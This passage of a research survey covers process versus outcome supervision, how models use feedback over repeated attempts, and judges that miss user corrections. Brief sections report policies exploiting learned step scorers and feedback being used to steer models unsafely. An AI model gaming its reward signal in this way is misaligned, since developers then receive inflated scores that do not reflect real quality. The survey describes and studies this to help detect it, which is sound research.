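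Labeling every *k*th step means that no step is more than *k* steps from the next label. In a chain of 200 steps with η = 0.9, judging a mistake in the first step from outcomes alone takes at least 14 billion chains. One label halfway reduces this minimum to about 380,000. Emadi proves that even spacing is best when every step blurs the signal equally. Otherwise, labels should be closer together where the blurring is strongest. To keep the number of samples polynomial, the number of labels has to grow almost in proportion to the length of the chain.

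Most of the tests used simulated chains. In one chain with 20 steps and three intermediate labels, spacing the labels evenly gave a worst-case error of 0.41, compared with 0.69 to 0.77 for three other arrangements. This result supports the mathematics but does not show how quickly the signal fades in real language models.

The lower bound applies to tests that use only final outcomes. A learner that recognizes when different solutions reach the same state can learn which late states lead to success and work backwards from them. Emadi argues that the coverage ratio grows exponentially in long reasoning chains, so the guarantee from Jia and colleagues helps little there.

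When an early mistake's effect on the answer fades over later steps, the mistake also matters less. If a million outcomes are not enough to detect whether a step was sound, a mistake there changes the success rate by less than about 0.05 percentage points under the current policy. Labels on such steps are useful mainly to developers who want the reasoning itself to be sound. If the later steps become more reliable, early mistakes affect the answer more, but they also become easier to detect from it.

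Developers also have to decide how to combine step labels. Emadi considers a chain of 100 steps, each right 99 percent of the time. On average 99 steps are right, but the whole chain is right only 37 percent of the time. Adding up the step labels therefore gives almost the full reward to a solution with one fatal error. Multiplying them would reward only flawless chains, but if each step is right 95 percent of the time, the gradient is less than 1 percent as large as with the sum. Emadi proposes starting with the sum and moving towards the product as the policy improves.

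### What experiments have compared

According to Lightman and colleagues, Uesato and colleagues (2022) found that process and outcome supervision led to similar final performance on grade-school mathematics. However, process supervision reduced the number of correct answers reached by faulty reasoning.

Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and many more labels. They fine-tuned their large reward models from GPT-4 and used them to choose among sampled solutions to 500 test problems. The reward model trained on process labels chose a correct solution for 78.2 percent of the problems, while the one trained on outcome labels did only slightly better than a majority vote among the answers. On recent science and mathematics exams, the process-trained model reached 72.9 percent, the outcome-trained model 63.8 percent, and the majority vote 61.3 percent.

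The two training sets were quite different, though. The outcome set was about ten times as large, while the process set favored wrong solutions that the current reward model scored highly. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained small reward models on identical solutions and changed only the labels. Their large process-trained model, rather than people, provided the process labels and one set of outcome labels. A second set of outcome labels came from an automatic check of the final answer. Process labels gave the best results at every amount of data, followed by the large model's outcome labels and then the answer check. The answer check approves solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, so some of the gap between it and process labels came from wrong labels. Comparing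 only those two would have overstated the value of knowing where a mistake is.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that training a *verifier*, a model that judges solutions, takes about *n*/ln *n* times as many examples with labels on the answer as with labels on each step, where *n* is the number of steps and the steps are not redundant. For 20 steps, the formula gives 6.7, which matches the measured ratio. The difference disappears if all the models that might have written the solutions produce the same distribution of intermediate steps, because labels on those steps then add no information.

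Outcome labels can also teach a model to find mistakes. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, had a model reason about a given solution, label each step, and then predict whether the outcome was correct. The reward depended only on this prediction. Since checking the steps helps predict the outcome, the training also improved the step labels. A model with 4 billion parameters, trained on 3,200 solutions with outcome labels, performed strongly on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical reasoning. The method depends on the model having no easier way to predict the outcome, such as using the length of the solution.

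These experiments trained systems that judge solutions. The evidence on training the policy itself is less clear. DeepSeek tried process reward models early while developing its reasoning model R1, then abandoned them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project from DeepSeek's report, the company found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. It also concluded that a policy would inevitably exploit a learned process reward, and that retraining the reward model would complicate the process.

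DeepSeek instead trained a precursor, R1-Zero, with GRPO and simple rules that rewarded correct answers and the right format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the final model performed strongly in mathematics and coding. This shows that a capable pretrained model can learn long reasoning without step labels. Accurate step labels might still have helped, since DeepSeek objected mostly that they were hard to obtain.

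### Why step labels may not help

Outcome labels sometimes provide the same information as step labels, as they do when a policy solves the example equation in half its attempts. Developers can test for this by giving the policy trained on outcome labels more rollouts. If it catches up with the policy trained on step labels, the step labels only made learning faster. They may still be worth using when rollouts are long and expensive.

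In other cases, the labels are inaccurate. Human labels are expensive, so many developers estimate them by having a model continue from each step and measuring how often it succeeds. A sign error gets a high score if the model usually corrects it, and a correct step gets a low score if it leads to a method the model handles badly. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) treats these errors as label noise. Its method for correcting the labels improved the identification of correct steps by up to 27 percentage points on the F1 score, which combines how many errors a model finds with how many of the steps it flags are wrong.

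A developer who wants every step to be correct needs to remove the mismatch between a step's effect on the chance of success and a human's verdict on the step. If the goal is instead to raise the share of correct answers, the theorem on advantages shows that the effect is a valid reward even when it disagrees with the verdict. The estimates of the effect still have to be accurate, and they have to be advantages rather than Q-values.

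Other automatic methods also miss errors. In a small test by Emadi, a program checked whether the calculations in each step of 50 solutions to grade-school problems were consistent. It approved at least 80 percent of the steps in eight solutions that had wrong final answers, and every step in six of those eight. It could not detect mistakes in setting up the problem or in reading off the answer. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that automatically generated step labels can be worse than judgements by people or language models, but that keeping only the labels on which several methods agree makes them more reliable.

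An inaccurate scorer does more damage when a policy trains against it, because the policy learns to produce steps that the scorer overrates. *VeriGate* (2026) therefore tries to add step scores to GRPO while keeping the more reliable check of the final answer. The survey describes another method, PRIME, which derives step rewards from outcome labels and keeps updating the reward model on the policy's own rollouts. Developers can detect this problem by having people label a sample of the policy's latest solutions. If the step scores rise but the human labels do not improve, the policy is exploiting the scorer.

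Even perfect labels may not be enough if the policy almost never produces the right step. Suppose that, after step 3, it subtracts 1 with probability 0.9, makes some other mistake with probability 0.099, and correctly adds 1 with probability 0.001. If negative labels eliminated the subtraction and the other options kept their relative probabilities, the right step would still occur only 1 percent of the time. Labels on the other mistakes would help, but the policy would have to make each mistake before it could unlearn it. Developers can check for this problem by giving the policy the first three correct steps and sampling many continuations. If hardly any add 1, training needs to include examples of the right step.

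The intermediate labels that made parity learnable showed the correct values, so they were demonstrations as much as feedback. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) compares learning from demonstrated steps with learning from final answers alone. When each step follows deterministically from the text before it, the number of examples needed does not depend on the length of the chain if the steps are demonstrated, but can grow in proportion to that length if only final answers are given. When the steps are random, no such general comparison holds at a fixed level of accuracy, and for some classes of models seeing the steps helps far more.

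## Why models given correct hints still repeat their mistakes

A written critique in the prompt avoids the losses described so far, because it isn't compressed into a number and its content doesn't have to be stored in the weights through a training update. The model only has to use the text it is given, yet it still repeats some mistakes after ten rounds of correction.

### Ten attempts with help from a model that sees the answer

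Jiang and colleagues designed the ten-attempt test in *Feedback Friction* to measure how much of a good critique a model uses. The models that answered the questions, called *solvers*, were three Llama models from Meta and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude was tested with and without extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before answering.

The nine tasks included AIME 2024 (a difficult American mathematics contest), GPQA (graduate-level science questions with four options), general-knowledge tests and trivia. Two others required multiplying five-digit numbers, one using ordinary arithmetic and the other treating the numbers as base 16, whose digits run from 0 to 9 and then A to F.

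The researchers compared three grades of feedback:

- **Binary:** the solver learns only that its answer was wrong.
- **Self-generated:** in a separate call, the solver model sees the correct answer, and a worked solution if one exists, and writes feedback for its own next attempt.
- **Strong-model:** GPT-4.1 mini, a model from OpenAI, writes the feedback from the same material.

The filter that masks the final answer hides the correct letter in multiple-choice questions and every accepted form of the name in trivia. In ordinary multiplication it also hides the partial products, because a solver that had them would only need to add them. In base-16 multiplication, which is harder, it leaves the partial products visible and hides only the final sum.

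The researchers compared each solver's accuracy with a *target accuracy*, the score of an ideal solver that used all the feedback it received. To set the target, they took the problems the solver got right and added the failures where it received good feedback but didn't use it, which they classed as resistance to feedback. They left out failures caused by faulty feedback. If a solver ends at 80 percent and 65 percent of its remaining failures are classed as resistance, the target is 80 + 0.65 × 20 = 93 percent. The gap between the solver's accuracy and the target is calculated from the share of failures classed as resistance, so it doesn't independently confirm that share.

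### Large gains followed by a plateau

Better feedback helped a lot. The table shows how many percentage points higher the Llama models scored, after all their attempts, with GPT-4.1 mini's feedback than with binary feedback.

| Solver | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +26.7 | +6.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +33.3 | +13.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +26.7 (to 73.3%) | +10.6 (to 96.5%) |

Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. After ten rounds, the best models were still 15 to 25 percent below target on AIME and 3 to 8 percent below on GPQA. Both versions of Claude solved almost all the ordinary multiplication problems, but no model got more than 20 percent of the base-16 problems right.

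Jiang and colleagues then sorted the problems that the two Claude versions never solved on four of the tasks, and attributed 62.8 to 100 percent of these failures to resistance, depending on the task and version. The highest shares come from very few problems. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a gap of 15 to 25 percent is about five to seven of them. On GPQA, the 85.7 percent for Claude with extended thinking would match six of seven failures.

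Faulty feedback caused 25 to 31 percent of the failures on TriviaQA and MMLU Pro, a general-knowledge test. For these tasks, GPT-4.1 mini had only the final answer. It had full solutions for AIME and GPQA, where faulty feedback caused none of the failures in three cases and 14.3 percent in the fourth. In one law question about an unpaid insurance premium, GPT-4.1 mini repeatedly argued for the wrong reading of the contract, although it had the correct option.

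Feedback from a critic that doesn't have the answer can help a model less than simply telling it whether its own answer is correct. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 82.8 percent on OmniMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, when it learned only whether its answers were correct, and 74.5 percent when it received feedback from the weaker GPT-5 mini.

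### What predicts a persistent mistake

A model might resist correction because it is confident in its answer. The published version of *Feedback Friction* supports this explanation. It reports that models resisted feedback on questions where their answers had low *semantic entropy*, which indicates high confidence. To calculate semantic entropy, one samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how evenly the samples are spread over the groups. If every sample gives the same answer, the entropy is zero, however much the wording varies. An early version of the paper had ruled out confidence as the explanation. It measured confidence by the average probability of the tokens in the first answer, and this did not predict how much the model would improve.

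This finding does not show that conviction makes a model reject criticism, because questions on which a solver nearly always gives the same wrong answer would look resistant even if feedback had no effect. A solver that ignored feedback and simply retried, with a 20 percent chance of success on each attempt, would get the right answer at least once in nine retries 87 percent of the time. With a 1 percent chance, it would do so 9 percent of the time.

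The other explanations had weaker support. Familiarity with the subject, measured by views of the relevant Wikipedia pages, had no consistent relation to improvement on trivia questions. Longer calculations also didn't make a solver more resistant to feedback. Llama 4 Scout's initial accuracy was 2.2 percent on five-digit multiplication and 0.9 percent on six-digit, but it improved more on the six-digit problems.

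The researchers also checked whether every model fails on the same questions. Of the GPQA questions that at least one of the three Llama models failed to solve, all three failed on only 7 percent. The figure was 0.7 percent for five-digit multiplication and 36 percent (5 of 14 problems) for AIME. Most persistent failures therefore depend on the model as well as the question.

### Missing skill or unused feedback

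When the hints leave out the answer, the solver still has to work it out. If it fails because it can't carry out one of the steps, calling that failure resistance to feedback would be misleading.

The multiplication tasks suggest that this happened. In ordinary arithmetic, the filter hid more of the working, yet Claude solved nearly every problem. In base 16, the models had the partial products to add up, but every model still failed on at least 80 percent of the problems. The obvious difference is that the models are bad at base-16 arithmetic. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this weakness also made the feedback worse, and they lowered the target accordingly, but the models did not reach the lower target either. To separate weak arithmetic from resistance to feedback, one could give the solver the partial products with no history and ask only for their sum. If it can't add them, its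 failure after feedback isn't evidence of resistance.

The researchers also had Llama 3.3 answer each question 100 times without feedback. On MMLU Pro, it got 257 questions right less than a tenth of the time. With feedback, its accuracy rose to 69.6 percent on these questions and reached 100 percent on the 570 that it nearly always got right unaided. The 257 hard questions made up about three quarters of those still unsolved after feedback. On five-digit multiplication, hard questions made up about nine tenths of those still unsolved. Persistent failures were thus concentrated among the questions the model was least able to answer unaided, although feedback helped it solve most of the hard MMLU Pro questions too.

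Lack of skill cannot explain the failures on multiple-choice questions, however. Each GPQA question has four options, so a model could find the answer by the fourth attempt, without knowing any science, if it avoided the rejected letters listed in its prompt. With binary feedback, Llama 4 Maverick was still wrong on about 14 percent of the questions after ten attempts. The researchers observed that models often stayed with one or two options instead of eliminating them.

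Some of this persistence may be reasonable. In an example that the paper presents as resistance, Llama 4 Scout was asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, also known as the Green Revolution. It chose wheat and cited Norman Borlaug, who bred high-yielding wheat varieties. Wheat is wrong according to the answer key, but historians commonly trace the Green Revolution to Borlaug's work in Mexico. The feedback named no other crop and contained only a suggestion to review the historical timeline. Scout repeated its answer, which is hard to call a failure of reasoning.

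Another example may involve both causes. The problem asks for the probability that a random point in a rectangle is closer to the center than to any corner. Scout answered 1/4, assuming that the region closer to the center is a smaller rectangle. The feedback explained that the boundary consists of slanting lines, each halfway between the center and a corner. When asked whether its understanding had changed, Scout said it had and correctly restated the point about slanting lines. It then described the region as a square and answered 1/4 again. Each slanting line cuts a quarter of the rectangle in half, so the right answer is 1/2. Scout contradicted feedback that it had just paraphrased, but it may also have been unable to work out the area of the region that the feedback described. The example also shows that a model's claim to have understood a correction is weak evidence that its next attempt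 will be right.

The classification of failures does not resolve this question. OpenAI's o4-mini classified them using the first five rounds and the reference solution. Its prompt listed six categories, including one for failing to follow the feedback and one for problems beyond the solver's knowledge. The published results merge the six into three and give no separate figure for problems beyond the solver's knowledge. Human annotators agreed with o4-mini on 96 percent of a sample, so the labels are consistent. But neither o4-mini nor a human can tell from a transcript whether a solver that didn't follow the feedback could have done so.

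### Wrong answers that stay in the prompt

Jiang and colleagues also tried to stop the solvers from repeating themselves. They first raised the *temperature*, a setting that makes sampling more varied, by 0.15 in each round. This helped very little, because the more varied answers seldom included the right one. They then had each solver produce 25 answers per round, discarded any it had already given, and picked one of the others at random. Accuracy rose on all kinds of tasks but stayed below the target.

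On multiple-choice questions, discarding old answers eliminates wrong options for the solver, so the gain doesn't mean the solver made better use of the explanations. The remaining failures are more revealing because, with four options, a solver can still be wrong after ten rounds only if, in most of those rounds, all 25 answers repeated options already known to be wrong.

One possible reason for such repetition is that the prompt contains every earlier answer. Language models tend to copy text from their context, and a record of a failure includes the text of the failed attempt. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured this effect in AI agents that call software tools or repair programs. When a call fails, the software that runs the agent usually adds the call and its error message to the prompt. Gumaan compared the probability of writing the same call again before and after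 this addition, and split the change in log-probability into two parts:

total change = effect of the call's text + effect of marking it as failed

Gumaan obtained the first part by replacing the error message with a neutral one that acknowledged the call without indicating whether it had worked. The second part is the further change from restoring the error message.

Among four candidate calls, the probability of repeating the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Having the call's text in the prompt accounted for 83 percent of the effect. In program repair, the error message did steer the models away from the faulty code, but their tendency to copy that code was stronger. Telling the models not to repeat the call made no difference. Deleting the failed attempt was worse, because it restored the prompt that had produced the mistake. Replacing the call with a description of what went wrong removed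 76 percent of the effect.

Gumaan's models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, and the tendency to copy was weaker in the larger ones, so the size of the effect in Claude or the larger Llama models is unknown. The result still suggests an easy variation on *Feedback Friction*, in which the solver would see a summary of its earlier mistakes instead of the wrong answers themselves.

Failed attempts in the prompt can sometimes help. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test on problems where every initial answer had failed. A critique from a large model raised accuracy from 0 to only 17 percent. Showing the model its other failed attempts, with no critique, raised it to 6.65 percent. Different attempts can contain different usable steps, whereas a model shown a single failed call has only that call to copy.

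### Tests on newer models

The solvers in *Feedback Friction* date from early 2025, and models have improved greatly since. The closest follow-up, *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026), gave GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models several rounds of feedback from a teacher model with access to the solution. The tasks covered advanced mathematics, programming contests, visual puzzles and general reasoning. The teacher revealed the solution in about 0.3 percent of cases. All four models left many problems unsolved, and the larger Gemini models generally did better than the smaller ones.

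This study also gives the best evidence that using feedback is a separate skill from solving mathematics problems. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about equally accurate on their first attempts at the problems, but GPT-5 gained more from feedback. The researchers also trained a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, in several ways. Ordinary reinforcement learning improved its first attempts as much as training on conversations with a teacher did, but only the version trained on conversations kept widening its lead as the feedback continued. Models without this training tended to repeat their initial answers. If a lack of mathematical skill fully explained the failure to use feedback, models with equally accurate first attempts should have gained about equally from it.

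Models used feedback much more successfully in *RefineBench* (2025), which contains 1,000 problems from 11 fields, with a checklist for grading each answer. Given targeted feedback, commercial models and open models with more than 70 billion parameters produced nearly perfect answers within five rounds. A checklist probably makes feedback easier to act on, since the model can repair an answer point by point, whereas a solver in *Feedback Friction* often had to find a new line of reasoning and get every step right.

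For models released in 2026, much of the evidence concerns error messages and test results from running code, which are correct but don't show how to fix the program. *PDEAgent-Bench* (2026) had GPT-5.4 write programs that solve partial differential equations, with up to three attempts. Feedback from running the programs raised the success rate from 46.0 to 59.8 percent with one software library, from 38.0 to 43.7 percent with a second, and from 19.2 to 26.8 percent with a third. The feedback mostly helped the model repair coding errors. Failures that required a different mathematical formulation usually remained, as one would expect if the model lacked the skill to fix them.

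More attempts and newer models bring much larger gains. In *RSI-PDEbench* (2026), a benchmark of similar problems, Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 59 of 210 tasks (28 percent) in a single run and 183 (87 percent) when it could run its programs, see numerical results and revise. The model got more attempts as well as feedback, so this comparison doesn't show how much the content of the results helped.

Retrying alone can account for all of a model's improvement after feedback. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) tested feedback on code models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, using tasks on which all of their initial attempts had failed. Some kinds of feedback worked better than others, but none beat sampling new programs from scratch with the same amount of output. In *Feedback Friction*, the comparison with binary feedback partly controls for retrying, since both conditions allow ten attempts.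 The 26.7 points that Llama 4 Maverick gained on AIME therefore came from the content of the feedback.

### What has changed since 2022

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer et al., 2022) found that only the largest models tested, with 175 billion parameters, acted on simple written feedback, such as a request to remove particular words from a sentence. Much smaller models can now act on such feedback. In the experiments by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, feedback even helped small models more than large ones, because the large ones fixed more of the errors without it. Size still helps on hard reasoning problems, where a model must do much more than understand the feedback.

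Models have also become better at interpreting what a user wants, though unevenly. Klissarov and colleagues asked two leading commercial models to "be concise" after a long explanation. One rewrote the explanation in a few sentences. The other treated the request as an instruction for future responses, replying that it would keep them short but leaving the explanation as it was.

Progress has been slower without feedback. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang and colleagues (2023) asked models to review and revise their own reasoning, and accuracy tended to fall. They pointed out that some earlier studies reporting success had used the answer key to decide when a model should stop revising, which kept it from changing correct answers.

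Two years later, *RefineBench* found much the same with stronger models. Without guidance, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.3 percent and GPT-5 scored 29.1 percent. Repeated revision raised Gemini's score by only 1.8 points and lowered that of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, by 0.1 points. Reasoning models already check their work before they answer, so a second check may find less.

*MM-OptBench* (2026) reports slightly larger gains on optimization problems that include images. One round of unaided revision raised Qwen3-VL-Plus's accuracy from 18.1 to 21.9 percent, and adding the solver's output raised it to 22.9 percent. Two other models also improved. But the researchers asked the models to revise only wrong answers, so revision could not change a correct answer to a wrong one, and the test does not contradict Huang and colleagues.

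A model that reviews its own work usually has the same blind spots as when it wrote the answer. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a separately trained critic improves reasoning where self-critique fails, and that self-review cannot supply knowledge the model lacks.

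## User corrections that work but are scored as failures

*Feedback Friction* used questions with known answers, so its researchers could tell whether a hint had worked. Most requests to chatbots, such as drafting an email or explaining code, have no answer key, so researchers often use a reward model or another language model to judge which of two answers is better. If that model fails to detect that an answer was corrected, useful feedback appears to have done nothing.

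### Training on complaints from real conversations

Chatbot users often give feedback without being asked, for example by telling the chatbot to label the y-axis of a plot it just drew. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, collected such messages from two public datasets. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where people compare chatbots, and WildChat from a service that was free to users in exchange for sharing their conversations. In the conversations the researchers labeled by hand, 109 of the 111 user messages from the fifth turn onwards contained feedback.

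They trained mainly on complaints. Praise was rare, and users sometimes gave it because the chatbot had complied with a harmful request.

GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than those in the conversations, wrote two new answers to each request where the user had complained about the original answer. For one it saw only the request, and for the other it also saw the original answer and the complaint. The researchers then fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on one kind of answer or the other, using 20,000 conversations each time. GPT-4 graded the trained models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and on WildBench, which has longer, more complex requests from real users.

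| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, request only | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, request only | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints raised the MT-Bench score in three of the four comparisons and lowered the WildBench score in all four. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, and that a model trained to infer unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. Some of the "complaints" were also not feedback. In the hand-labeled conversations, only 61 percent of the messages that the automatic detector flagged as feedback were correctly flagged.

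The researchers also had a reward model compare the two kinds of answer. Given only the original request, it preferred the answer written with the complaint 19 percent of the time on LMSYS and 9 percent on WildChat. Given the complaint too, it preferred that answer 48 and 44 percent of the time. Much of the gap therefore came from withholding the complaint from the reward model, but the answers written with it were still preferred less than half the time. One reason may be that only these answers started from the weaker model's draft, so they could inherit its other faults.

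### Corrections with and without the feedback

Don-Yehiya and colleagues avoided this problem by having a model revise the same faulty answer with and without the feedback. They planted one type of error by removing a crucial detail, such as the condition that limits a database command to deleting inactive users. Without that condition, the command deletes every user.

Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B made the revisions. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then checked whether each revision had fixed the problem, using a description of the right fix for planted errors but only the user's complaint for real conversations.

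On planted errors, feedback raised the larger model's success rate from 86.3 to 95.6 percent and the smaller one's from 42.7 to 77.9 percent. (The paper's tables list 49.2 and 80.8 percent for the smaller model, a gain of 32 points instead of 35.) On real conversations, feedback raised the larger model's success rate from 70 to 89 percent and the smaller one's from 26 to 53 percent.

Vaguer feedback helped less. Naming the problem without giving the fix raised the smaller model's success rate on planted errors by about 17 points, and saying only that the answer was wrong raised it by about 10.

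### A judge that prefers the uncorrected answer

The researchers next showed Gemini 3.1 Pro the request and both revisions, but this time not the feedback, and asked which revision was better. For the larger model on real conversations, Gemini chose the revision written without feedback in 55 percent of cases and the one written with feedback in 33 percent. For the smaller model, the figures were 52 and 35 percent.

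These preferences are not necessarily mistakes, because if both revisions fix the problem, the one made without feedback may be better in other ways. The researchers therefore looked only at cases where the revision with feedback fixed the problem and the other did not.

| Problem and revising model | Cases | Judge prefers corrected answer | Judge prefers uncorrected answer | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
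| Planted, larger model | 205 | 54.6% | 39.0% | 6.3% |
| Planted, smaller model | 574 | 80.8% | 17.3% | 1.9% |
| Real, larger model | 215 | 34.0% | 62.8% | 3.3% |
| Real, smaller model | 274 | 54.0% | 40.5% | 5.5% |

The judge could recognize planted errors when they were almost the only difference between two texts. It preferred an original answer to its damaged copy 97 to 99 percent of the time, depending on the type of error. Two separate revisions differ in many places, so a judge that overlooks the error will choose on other grounds, such as layout or wording. Revisions made without feedback did contain a larger share of stylistic changes, while those made with feedback contained more content changes.

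Further polish did not lead the judge to favor corrected versions. The researchers had the larger model revise its uncorrected revisions again, once with the feedback and once without. In 123 cases, only the version with feedback fixed the problem, and the judge preferred that version 34.2 percent of the time.

### Errors that a model can neither fix nor notice

Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspected that a model tends to misjudge the same errors it cannot fix unaided. To test this, they had the larger model judge the smaller model's 574 pairs of revisions, in each of which exactly one was correct. They couldn't use the larger model's own revisions, because when both revisions in a pair fix an error, neither is the right choice.

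The larger model had already tried to fix the same planted errors itself. It chose the correct revision 87.7 percent of the time for errors it had fixed without feedback, and 72.2 percent of the time for errors where it had needed feedback. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, a 2025 critique of language models as judges, had argued that a model's performance on a task may affect its validity as a judge of that task.

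The difference of 15.5 points supports the link but doesn't show that one weakness causes the other, since a subtle error may be harder both to fix and to detect. The judge was right in nearly three quarters of the harder cases, so a model can often detect an error it can't fix.

A judge much stronger than the model it evaluates makes fewer of these mistakes. On the smaller model's pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 80.8 percent of the time, compared with 67.6 percent when the smaller model judged its own revisions. On the larger model's pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 54.6 percent of the time and the larger model 54.4 percent. In a small test with another reviser, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 95.2 percent of the time. The risk is therefore greatest for developers who are improving their strongest model and have no better one to judge it.

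### What happens if the judge supplies the training signal

Suppose developers use this judge's verdicts as preference pairs for direct preference optimization. In the 215 real cases from the larger model, 65 percent of the pairs, excluding ties, would mark the uncorrected answer as better. Training would then push the policy away from the correction, even though the user had supplied it and the reviser had used it. Collecting more verdicts from the same judge would not help, because its mistakes mostly favor the uncorrected answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did no training, but they expect the problem to carry over to it.

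Imperfect scores can still be useful for removing bad data. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite its answers based on users' follow-up messages, then trained it to prefer the rewrites to the originals. They discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality data. This filter could remove real corrections, but training improved the model's results on real users' requests by 23.4 points with filtering and only 2.5 without.

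In the same study, training on rewrites guided by feedback gave a win rate of 52.0 percent against ChatGPT's original answers, compared with 46.3 percent for training on rewrites from scratch. OpenAI's o3 judged these comparisons, so the results could share the bias that Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe. If so, the bias probably lowered the win rate for feedback-guided rewrites, which was still the higher of the two.

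Jin and colleagues also simulated users who pointed to a faulty step in a mathematical solution without correcting it. Training on the resulting rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5 to 31.8 percent. These benchmarks have known answers, so a judge's preferences can't explain the gain. However, the researchers compared the trained model only with the model before this training, so the gain may not come entirely from the users' comments.

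One remedy is to show the judge the user's complaint. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, this greatly changed the reward model's preferences. The judge can then check whether the new answer resolves the complaint, but it may also reward an answer that follows a mistaken complaint.

Developers can also do without a judge. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) measure how the probability of each token in an answer changes when the model also sees the user's next message. Training then shifts the model's probabilities for those tokens in the same direction. After training on 14,000 real conversations selected for feedback, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 83.9 to 85.0 percent on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. The smaller Qwen3-4B also improved on IFEval, but its score on hard mathematics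 and coding prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8. The researchers warn that the method cannot distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behavior.

### Why the results on real conversations are less certain

The judge did worst on real conversations, but the evidence there is also the weakest. Don-Yehiya and colleagues relied on the automated check to find cases where only the feedback had fixed the problem. The check's agreement with human annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.81 on planted errors but only 0.24 on real conversations.

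Some of the 215 real cases are therefore probably misclassified, and in those the judge may have been right to prefer the other revision. When a user says only "that is incorrect", the check has no information about what a correct answer would contain. The planted errors give firmer evidence, and on those the judge chose the larger model's corrected answer only 54.6 percent of the time. It is unclear how well people would have done, because annotators in a small trial found the long answers very hard to compare.

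The results on real conversations also exclude about half of the user feedback, which the researchers' filter classified as personal. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1 percent of the filter's decisions.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, split each feedback message into separate points. Qwen3-8B classified only 19 percent of the points in real feedback as corrections that every good answer would need, 43 percent as optional refinements, and 38 percent as giving no reliable direction for improving the answer. Real users gave fully usable feedback on 50.4 percent of tasks, compared with 97.0 percent for simulated users, so experiments with simulated feedback may make learning from users look easier than it is.

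Treating every refinement as a general rule can make a model worse. In one experiment, accuracy on IFEval was 69.7 percent when a separate component decided whether a refinement suited the request, and 67.6 percent when training made both corrections and refinements part of the model's default behavior.

Users can also be wrong about whether the model succeeded. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) retrained small models every night on the attempts that simulated users seemed to approve of. In customer-service tasks where the customer could not see the outcome, 80 percent of the attempts selected for training were ones where the model had failed but the customer had thanked it. The system had classified the customers' reactions correctly, but the customers didn't know the task had failed.

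### Where the two studies conflict

Liu and colleagues and Don-Yehiya and colleagues both found that a judge who doesn't see the user's complaint tends to prefer answers written without it. Liu's team took this as a sign that feedback doesn't always improve an answer, while Don-Yehiya's team attributed it to faulty evaluation.

The second explanation fits the low win rates of 19 and 9 percent, which the reward model gave when its input left out the complaint. It fits the win rates of 48 and 44 percent less well, because in those cases the input included what the user had asked for.

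Only Liu and colleagues trained a model on the feedback, so the studies do not conflict about training. GPT-4 may have missed some improvements when it graded WildBench, but neither study tested this. Liu and colleagues used complaints of every kind, including personal ones, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried to keep only those that would improve the answer for everyone.

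## Turning written critiques into lasting changes in the model

Most people want a good answer from a model on the first try. No critique exists at that point, so training with critiques has to improve the answers the model gives without them.

Rewarding successful revisions is often not enough to make a model apply a critique's lessons on its first attempt. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), Song, Chen and colleagues had a model answer, read a critique and revise, and used GRPO to reward both attempts. The model mainly learned to respond to critiques. Its second attempts improved, but on most tasks its first attempts were no better than after ordinary single-attempt training.

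### Training on revisions and on the critiques themselves

Song and colleagues' first remedy is to train the model on its own revised answers:

1. The model answers the prompt.
2. A critic writes a critique of the answer.
3. The model revises the answer with the critique in view.
4. Training makes a successful revision more likely in response to the prompt alone.

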